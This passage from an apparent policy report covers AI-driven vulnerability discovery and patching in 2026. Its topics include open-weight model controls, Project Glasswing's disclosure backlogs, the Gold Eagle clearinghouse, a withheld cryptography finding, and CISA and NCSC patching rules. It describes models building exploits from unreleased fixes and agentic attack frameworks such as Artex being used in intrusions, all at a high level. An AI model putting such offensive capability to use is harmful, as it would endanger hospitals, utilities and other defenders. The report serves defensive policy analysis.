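A government could try to lengthen the head start by stopping developers from publishing the weights of cyber-capable models. In the United States, the law makes this difficult. Vagle (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Thorlin (*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that an export rule from January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights.

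Export controls are also poorly suited to open publication. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the country.

The more serious practical problem is that the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing model weights would not bind developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push users in other countries towards Chinese models.

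American officials have looked for ways to pressure Chinese developers and the companies that distribute their models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and some have called for making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Liability for hosting might stop casual misuse, because models as large as GLM-5.2 need expensive hardware. But CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, and a well-funded criminal group could do the same.

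Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power may be one such chokepoint. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips and some remote use of foreign data centres (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Such a rule might delay the training of the next model, but it cannot remove copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

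Governments could also regulate how developers publish weights without banning publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but calls for developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. For open-weight models, most of this work has to happen before publication, since users can remove safeguards afterwards. Z.ai did some of this work voluntarily when it spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A three-month delay would have given defenders much more time, but an American or British rule could not have required a company in Beijing to wait.

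## How flaws found by AI get reported and repaired

A head start over attackers is useful only if somebody repairs the flaws that defenders find. In 2026, repair was much slower than discovery. Anthropic wrote in May that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them.

### From a suspected flaw to a published patch

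Suppose a model scans the image library behind the hospital's booking system from the earlier example, reports the missing size check, and attaches a file that triggers a crash. Models have made this step easy. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software.

Somebody then has to confirm the flaw. For the image library, a program can do most of the checking by opening the attached file and watching what happens in memory. Confirming other flaws requires knowing what the software is supposed to do. If the booking system lets a receptionist open letters from another clinic, that could be a serious leak or a deliberate feature, and the code alone may not show which.

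Specialists disagree about how serious a problem false alarms still are. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, called the concern "probably a bit outdated" in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Anthropic audited 1,752 of its findings, and 90.6 percent were real, according to DevTake. But if the same share held for all 23,019 findings, someone would still have to identify and discard more than 2,100 false alarms.

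The next step is to rank the flaw's severity. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its open-source findings as high or critical, but severity also depends on who uses the software, which a model can't determine from a library's code alone. The same crash is far more serious in a hospital system that accepts files from strangers than in a program for viewing holiday photos. Governments can help because they know which industries and products hostile groups are currently attacking.

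The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, and both keep the details private while the maintainer prepares a patch. This process, called coordinated disclosure, usually includes a deadline so that the maintainer cannot ignore the report indefinitely. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the NSA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies co-signed, sets out how software suppliers should receive such reports.

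Someone who finds a flaw can ask CISA to coordinate its disclosure if they cannot reach the right person or if the flaw affects many companies. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* directs reports to VINCE, a secure platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Finders may stay anonymous, though this limits their part in the discussion.

While a flaw awaits repair, its finder can prove what it knows without revealing it. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full report. Nobody can practically reconstruct the report from the code. Once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the report, and anyone can recalculate the code to check that the text has not changed.

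Models can also write the repair, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. The maintainer still has to check that the repair doesn't break anything. Suppose a hospital scanned half its letters on an old scanner that always records the wrong image width. If the patch makes the image library reject such files, the hospital can no longer open those letters after installing it. A model can run the library's existing tests, but these may not include a file from that scanner.

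Finally, the maintainer publishes the patch with a notice that describes the flaw and gives its CVE number. The patch itself reveals the flaw, and GLM-5.3 has built exploits from Mozilla fixes that had not yet shipped. If ten other products contain copies of the library, their makers therefore need the fix in advance so that they can all publish on the same day. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reports that AI-found flaws are overwhelming the CVE system and reducing the quality of its data.

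Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch is available. In March, the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Found, confirmed and repaired

Project Glasswing's best-known figure is the more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic and its partners found. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks repairs only for the open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. Coopersmith (2026) copied out the totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The security company VulnCheck analysed the public ledger again about five months after Glasswing's launch.

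| Open-source findings | 22 May | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | About 26,000 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,545 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 |

The later totals for suspected and reported flaws are calculated from VulnCheck's counts and percentages. The 2,545 reports include two duplicates and 245 that Anthropic's ledger marks as withdrawn.

Two backlogs explain why few of Glasswing's findings have been fixed. Roughly 90 percent had not reached a maintainer, because Anthropic and its contractors must first confirm them and write them up. Maintainers had fixed about 8 percent of the findings they received. People often say that under 1 percent of Glasswing's findings have been fixed, but this figure combines both backlogs and so makes maintainers look much slower than they are. It also includes suspected flaws that may not exist.

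Even so, the second backlog is growing. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 950 more reports and learned of 105 more fixes, or about 30 fixes a month. At that rate, maintainers would need almost six years to deal with the 2,096 reports still open. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that, according to the May figures, maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without details. The ledger now provides some of those details, but outsiders still cannot examine a flaw until somebody fixes it. The flaws that partners found in their own products are even harder to track.

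Organisations that repair their own code can move much faster. DevTake reports that customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A company's programmers can approve a change to their own software the same day, without convincing an outside maintainer that the flaw is real. These patches may also have been easier, so the comparison does not show that volunteers work slowly.

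Large software makers are also fixing flaws faster. Martin reports that the NCSC's Richard Horne said in November that major providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand the month before. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Somebody has to review each of those patches, which works out to more than 30 a day. Horne credited AI with speeding up both discovery and repair, but he did not say how many of the vulnerabilities AI had found or how many were serious.

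The British government is searching its own networks too. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and grew to cover live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues". Like Anthropic's 23,019, this figure counts potential issues, so it is not comparable with the kernel's thousand patches.

### The load on volunteer maintainers

Much of the software that companies depend on has only a few maintainers, who may work on it in their spare time. They were already getting many worthless AI-written bug reports before Glasswing's accurate ones arrived. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Disclosure expert Katie Moussouris's company, Luta Security, describes maintainers as "drowning" in AI output.

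A false report can take a maintainer as long to check as a true one. Suppose the image library's volunteer has five hours a week and receives 20 reports, each of which takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take ten hours, leaving her no time to fix any real flaws. Fewer false reports would waste less of her time, but if all 20 were real, she would be even further behind because she would have more flaws to fix.

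Anthropic's original funding was mostly credits for using the model, worth up to 25 times the $4 million it donated to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but they cannot pay a volunteer to take a week off work. The donations would come to about $174 for each of the 23,019 suspected flaws, and the foundations that received the money have other work to fund.

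Maintainers can apply for access to Claude through Anthropic's open-source programme. In June, Anthropic said it was discussing with others how to review and patch many more open-source flaws, and was working on reports that are easier to act on. A good report to the image library's maintainer would include the crashing file, a proposed patch, and a test that fails before the patch and passes after it. She could then review a patch instead of writing one, but she would still have to read it carefully, because someone could hide a new flaw in a patch that looks helpful.

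Several industry groups have started to share this work. The Linux Foundation has created Akrites, Chainguard has created Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have launched Lightwell. If these groups also coordinate with each other, they could prevent five companies from each reporting the same flaw to the same maintainer.

### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for flaws so that participants do not duplicate work. It also looks for flaws itself, confirms them, and helps decide which to repair first and how to distribute the patches.

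The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse mainly coordinates work and does not direct companies to fix flaws. If a software maker leaves a serious report unanswered, officials can only press it to act or use a power outside Gold Eagle.

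Gold Eagle takes in reports through VINCE. It is meant to supplement private disclosure channels and uses automation for the first sorting of reports, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A team of government and industry engineers then works on the repairs, according to an official cited in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

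The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws. Its administrators were still building a system to pass details to the organisations that needed them without leaks. In August, CISA published a fact sheet on how the system would process reports. That month, Moussouris urged the government to establish a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to repair.

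Some experts doubt that the clearinghouse is necessary. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and that Congress had given the government's part to CISA. Moussouris objected that the Treasury lacks relationships with researchers and maintainers. The Treasury does know the banks, some of which were among the first users of Mythos. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government clearinghouses have failed to deliver timely, useful information, citing an older federal system for sharing threat data.

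The case for Gold Eagle is stronger for the few flaws that affect many industries at once. The maker of one product can repair it without federal help. But if the image library is part of hospital, bank and power-company systems, somebody has to find all the affected suppliers and tell them in the right order. This takes people as well as software, and Moussouris warned that the Carnegie Mellon team did not have the money for enough analysts. Without them, reports could wait weeks or months for review.

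Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate to report flaws. When a bank reports a flaw in its own systems, regulators or people suing the bank could use that admission against it, a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which was due to expire in September 2026. The official quoted by The Record said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

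### A store of unrepaired flaws

A clearinghouse has to hold details of flaws that haven't been fixed yet, so an attacker who broke into it could get hundreds of usable zero-days at once. Moussouris calls such a store a "juicy target" because an attacker would no longer have to break into each software project separately.

Federal agencies have not always protected their own secrets well. Luta Security points out that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. In November, a cyber incident hit systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). A company deciding whether to send Gold Eagle an unrepaired flaw would reasonably ask about both cases, though neither shows that Gold Eagle is insecure.

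The NSA's role creates another conflict because the agency protects American military and intelligence networks but also spies on foreign ones, and an unrepaired flaw in widely used software can help it spy. Publishing a patch to protect American hospitals, for example, would also close the NSA's route into a foreign ministry. The US government has long used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh these interests when it discovers a flaw. The executive order does not mention that process or forbid the NSA from using what the clearinghouse receives.

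Attackers can exploit a flaw even after a patch is available, as they did in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. The attack used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit for Windows. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

The operators could reduce both risks by storing less. To recognise duplicate reports, they need to know which part of a program is faulty, but they usually don't need a working exploit. They could leave exploits with the finder, delete technical details after the patch comes out, and record who looks at each report. A written ban on intelligence use, with an outside inspector to check the access records, would address the NSA's conflict more directly. It might also persuade foreign software makers, who have the most reason to worry about that conflict, to take part.

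### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

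Coordinated disclosure works badly for a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption method, because no maintainer can repair it. An image library's developer can fix a missing check by adding two lines, but a mathematical weakness affects every program that follows the method correctly. The remedy is to adopt a different standard, which both ends of a connection have to support. A hospital may have to replace equipment that cannot be updated and wait for its software suppliers to adopt the new standard.

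The change also cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. For example, a new standard adopted in 2028 would not protect patient records copied in 2026 if they became readable in 2030.

The public learned about the findings in a confusing order. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that he had been briefed but could not give all the details. He advised people to assume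 that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of encryption methods.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them slightly or break them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes increasingly dire speculation in the absence of these details. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity companies' shares rose.

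There is good reason to withhold the details, because a rival laboratory that knew even the name of an algorithm would know where to point its own model. But secrecy may not last long. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same. The companies note that there are also laboratories outside the United States.

Secrecy also makes it hard for defenders to set priorities. A bank with hundreds of encrypted systems cannot tell which to replace first, and independent cryptographers cannot check whether the assessment of "no immediate threat" is right. Sometimes they can make a partial check. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. A method that makes an attack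 somewhat faster is harder to verify, and experts may need to study the mathematics.

Anthropic was more open about other cryptographic results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November, the company published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography after sharing it with the government and an outside group of cryptographers. A similar group could review the secret findings under a confidentiality agreement and publish its view of how urgent they are.

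The lattice result also complicates the remedy, because some of the new post-quantum standards rely on lattices. Anthropic said that its attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice they use. The NSA left its recommendations unchanged. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness depends more on agility, the ability to replace algorithms quickly, than on faith in any one of them. An organisation that builds the new standard into its products as rigidly as the old one may have to repeat the whole migration.

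For systems that cannot change yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. A presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until 2031 to change digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details of what they found, now plan to change their own systems by mid-2027.

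## What organisations are told to do about patching and cyber hygiene

Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so the hospital that uses the image library has to install the update before somebody writes an exploit.

AI has made the attacker's part faster and cheaper. GLM-5.3, for example, built exploits from Firefox fixes. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites an estimate by the security vendor Checkmarx that the median time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from 840 days in 2018 to under two days now. This comparison probably exaggerates the change. It can only cover flaws that attackers have exploited, which are a small minority. And if Checkmarx groups flaws by year of disclosure, the recent figure leaves out flaws that attackers will exploit later.

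Organisations were already getting slower at patching before Mythos Preview. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are already using. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Verizon also found that about 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, making this a more common starting point than stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of its report.

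The number of patches is growing too. The Record reports that in spring 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI finds flaws that have gone unnoticed for years.

### The NCSC's priorities

The NCSC published its most urgent advice on 1 December, the day AISI reported the Zero Energy results. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) is addressed to all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists the NCSC's three priorities in order.

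1. **Systems connected to the internet.** Organisations should disconnect every system that doesn't need to be online. For the rest, they should know what is exposed, keep it up to date, watch it continuously for signs of an intruder, and be able to isolate and restore it. The NCSC wants patches on these systems "within hours (rather than days)".
2. **Old systems.** If an internet-facing system is too old to scan, patch or monitor, its owner should plan to replace or remove it. Until then, the owner should assume that somebody may already have broken in.
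3. **The rest of the network.** Organisations should strengthen login checks, keep tested backups, rehearse their response to an attack and remove unsupported software.

Disconnecting a system comes first because it keeps outsiders away from all of the system's flaws, including those nobody has found yet, while a patch fixes only the flaws it was written for. The NCSC suggests moving many systems behind a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect only after they log in. The VPN can still be reached from the internet, so it becomes one of the most important systems to patch.

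Login checks matter because a patch does not stop an intruder who has a valid password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a person's phone or computer, so there is no password to steal. Where passkeys aren't possible, it recommends asking for a second proof of identity.

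Monitoring and backups limit the damage when the other measures fail. A hospital that has never practised restoring its booking system may discover during an attack that the backup is incomplete, or that the intruder can delete it.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. It also warns against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, and says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date.

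### Fewer systems or faster patches?

Suppose the hospital group has 40 internet-facing systems with the same flaw and patches all of them 14 days after the fix comes out. Its exposure is 40 × 14 = 560 system-days. If it had 10 such systems and patched them after 2 days, its exposure would be 20 system-days.

The result depends on when attackers start exploiting a vulnerability. Mandiant found that exploits came an average of seven days before patches, so the second column adds a week of exposure for every system.

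| Change | Attacks start when the patch comes out | Attacks start 7 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None: 40 systems, 14 days | 560 | 840 |
| Faster patching only: 40 systems, 2 days | 80 | 360 |
| Fewer systems only: 10 systems, 14 days | 140 | 210 |
| Both: 10 systems, 2 days | 20 | 90 |

Faster patching cuts exposure by 86 percent if attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, but by only 57 percent if they have a week's head start. Disconnecting systems cuts it by 75 percent in both cases. With these numbers, the two changes are equally good when attackers start two days before the patch.

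System-days are a rough measure. They give a public web page and a patient database equal weight, and they count the 30 disconnected systems as safe. An intruder who gets into the network another way can still attack those systems, so they also need the patch, though less urgently.

Fast patching can also break things, as at the hospital whose old scanner produces files that the patched image library rejects. A bad VPN update could lock out every doctor who works remotely. It is safer to test the patch on a copy of the system, then install it on one or two live systems before the rest, and keep the old version in case something goes wrong. If there isn't time for that, the hospital can disconnect the system until it has tested the patch, provided patients can do without the system for a day.

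### What CISA has ordered

Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives on defending civilian federal systems. CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the president signed the order. The directive gives agencies three calendar days to deal with the most serious vulnerabilities (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). They can fix the vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet.

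Agencies set the deadline for each vulnerability by answering four questions:

- Can people reach the system from the internet?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

A vulnerability that meets all four criteria gets the three-day deadline, and the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

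If the hospital with the faulty image library belonged to a federal agency, the flaw might at first meet three of the criteria. The hospital's booking system is online, a program could upload the malicious image automatically, and the exploit might give total control. Once CISA learned that criminals were using the flaw and added it to the catalogue, the hospital would have three days to fix it. Taking the booking system offline could give the hospital longer.

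CISA's guidance also covers how to look for an intruder. Within two hours of a flaw's entry in the catalogue, an agency should work out whether it needs to investigate. It should save the contents of the computer's memory before applying the patch, because restarting the machine would erase that evidence. By the end of the third day, it should have a report on what happened and what to do next.

Agencies had until 7 August to update their policies and until 7 December to start meeting the new deadlines. CISA was already setting short deadlines for particular flaws before December. On 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order to address flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, by 29 October. It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

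The directive may save work as well as create it. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

The British advice is to patch faster, but nobody has to follow it. CISA's deadlines are mandatory for federal agencies and only recommended for everyone else.

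### Help for hospitals, banks and utilities

The executive order also directed CISA to help small operators get defensive tools. *CISA Strengthens Commitment to SLTT Governments* describes some free services the agency already offered state and local bodies, including phishing tests and scans of their internet-facing systems. A CISA (2025) fact sheet on its shared services for critical infrastructure lists energy, water, communications, healthcare and transport as eligible sectors, but not banking. It adds that future services depend on yearly funding from Congress.

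Some of this help has since shrunk. In September, CISA stopped offering six free security assessments because of its workload, according to Geller's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026). The next month, it began a yearlong review of its services while rebuilding after staff cuts, as DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026) reports. Former officials and industry leaders had feared in May that the agency could no longer help utilities and banks prepare, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

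Other programmes have partly filled the gap. In July, suspected Iran-linked hackers attacked water utilities in at least 12 states and caused several temporary shutoffs, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The White House and Texas then started Project Watershed 250, a pilot to protect local water utilities. In October the administration extended the idea with Project Lifeline 250, which offers free help to hospitals in South Carolina (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*).

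The Water Watch Center, which opened in August, had heard from more than 100 water systems in 26 states by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). That is a quick start, but it is a small share of the roughly 50,000 US community water systems.

Community banks may have to look to private companies for help. OpenAI's Daybreak for America gives regional banks, local governments and utilities access to models, and includes a pilot to train state and local defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

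### Have attacks increased?

In June, the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies predicted in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that frontier AI would transform both cyber attack and defence within months, not years.

By late September, software makers had published patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true on 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual review. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

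The two November statements can both be true, because the first compared exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the second concerned attackers who used AI against old weaknesses. Martin gives no figures for the rise, so its size is unclear. Some of the rise may be due to investigators getting better at recognising AI tools.

The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through an attack and were originally built for authorised testing. The most prominent in November was Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use Artex. These frameworks search more thoroughly than human attackers and learn immediately from their failures.

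They also leave many signs for defenders to notice, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. It says good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. But a forgotten login key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes, so organisations have less time to correct their mistakes.

The June alert was therefore right that attacks would change within months, but so far the NCSC has described an increase in familiar attacks rather than a fundamental change. The NCSC expects worse, and according to Martin, its annual review calls it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

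### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI helps attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's program can easily check whether an exploit worked, and AI agents do well at tasks with such a clear signal because they can keep trying until something works. Defenders often have no such signal. If nobody breaks into a hospital in the month after it adds a firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

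Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed exploit usually wastes a little of an attacker's time, but a bad firewall rule can cut doctors off from patient records. Chismon concludes that a person has to approve each defensive action and answer for the result, which slows the defence. He says some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down their systems and a botched defence that does the same.

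The NCSC says in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders control the network, so they can install sensors, change how it works and decide what counts as normal behaviour. An attacker has to discover all of this from outside. The Five Eyes agencies and Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic also expect AI to improve defence over time.

These views are compatible, because Chismon is describing the present and the annual review says that defenders will keep their advantage only with investment and careful adoption. The difficulty he describes mainly affects organisations that have to change live systems. It matters less when a model is looking for flaws in a software maker's code, because the model gets a clear signal when the program crashes and can work on a copy without endangering anyone.

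How quickly the balance shifts may therefore depend on whether defenders can make automated actions safe to undo. Chismon's team suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An AI agent could disconnect one receptionist's laptop for ten minutes without much risk, but shutting down a hospital's whole network should require a person's approval. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Chismon warns organisations not to wait for such systems, which are not yet reliable enough.

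### Why advice is not enough

Advice helps only organisations that can follow it. Many state and local bodies in the United States already struggle to list their systems, patch them and hire security staff, according to Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026). In some places the head of IT may also be the school nurse, who is unlikely to install an update within hours when nursing work is urgent.

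Old equipment is even harder to patch. A hospital's imaging machine may work well but depend on a computer whose maker stopped publishing patches years ago. Replacing the machine would be expensive, and disconnecting it could stop doctors from sharing images. Patches exist for other systems, but operators cannot easily shut those systems down to install them. A water plant may have to keep its pumps running until a backup is ready, even if the official deadline for patching comes sooner.

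Even organisations that can afford better security have a financial incentive to put it off. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne blames decades of "tech on the cheap", including delayed upgrades and systems kept in use after their makers stopped supporting them. An organisation that delays an upgrade keeps all the savings, but its customers and patients share the harm if it is attacked. Whitehouse has made a similar point about manufacturers, saying that they know how to build secure products but don't have enough commercial reason to do so.

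The NCSC has forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. More advice will mostly help organisations whose systems keep pace.

### Four levers

Governments can go beyond advice in four main ways.

| Lever | Example | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding directives | CISA's three-day deadline | Federal civilian agencies | A deadline does not provide staff or new equipment |
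| Product rules | Britain's planned consultation on liability for insecure products | Technology companies, and through them their customers | Slow, and of little help with equipment already in use |
| Procurement | Certification rules for cloud services | Companies that want government contracts | No hold over companies that don't sell to the government |
| Subsidy | Free scans, grants and model access | Organisations that cannot pay | Funding can end, and recipients may lack staff |

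FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has brought its new patching rules forward to match CISA's directive. Suppliers must follow them from 7 December 2026, and those that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification (FedRAMP, 2026). The original plan gave them until January 2028. Suppliers are also told to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence to the contrary. A hospital that uses the same cloud service may benefit from the faster patches even if it has no power over the supplier.

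Product rules could have the widest effect, because a manufacturer can fix a flaw once for all its customers. Britain has only announced a consultation on holding technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Any such law would need to treat the image library's unpaid maintainer differently from a company that sells hospital software containing her code. Otherwise, volunteers might stop publishing their work.

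Subsidies are the most direct help for small utilities, but their value depends on what they pay for. Starks's *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (2026) reports that in September, House Democrat Josh Gottheimer and sponsors from both parties proposed a $100 million CISA pilot to give critical infrastructure operators free access to frontier models. Split equally among community water systems alone, that would be about $2,000 each. Summer Craze Fowler, a security expert quoted in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), says access won't help operators whose staff don't know what to do with a model. She asks who at a local water company would build the controls that keep the model from doing damage.

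A binding three-day deadline would not solve that problem for a water company with one IT employee, and a fine would leave it with less money for repairs. A shared regional team could patch systems for dozens of such companies and replace their oldest internet-facing equipment first. Once that help was in place, a deadline would be much more reasonable.

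## What countries can do about dependence on foreign models

A hospital can patch its booking system without AI, but defenders need strong models to find flaws before attackers do. Defenders outside the United States mostly have to rely on American models. Anthropic and OpenAI choose which foreign organisations may use their restricted models, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could overrule that choice.

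### Four things a country may lack

Politicians use "dependence" for several problems that have different remedies. A country may lack:

- use of the strongest models to defend its own software and networks
- early sight of new models, so that its experts can test them before release
- a say in who else gets the models
- assurance that its access will last

A country can have the ability to test foreign models, the power to regulate them or secure access to them without having the other two. Britain's AISI has tested many models before their release, but Britain could not stop Washington from cutting off British users. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but it cannot control who uses the model elsewhere. A bank in Tokyo may use an American model every day with no assurance that it will still have access the following week.

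### How the June restrictions looked from abroad

European officials spent the spring of 2026 trying to get ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos Preview. The European Central Bank had called euro-area banks together after learning that the model had found flaws in widely used financial software, according to The Next Web. Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing after talks with the European Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June.

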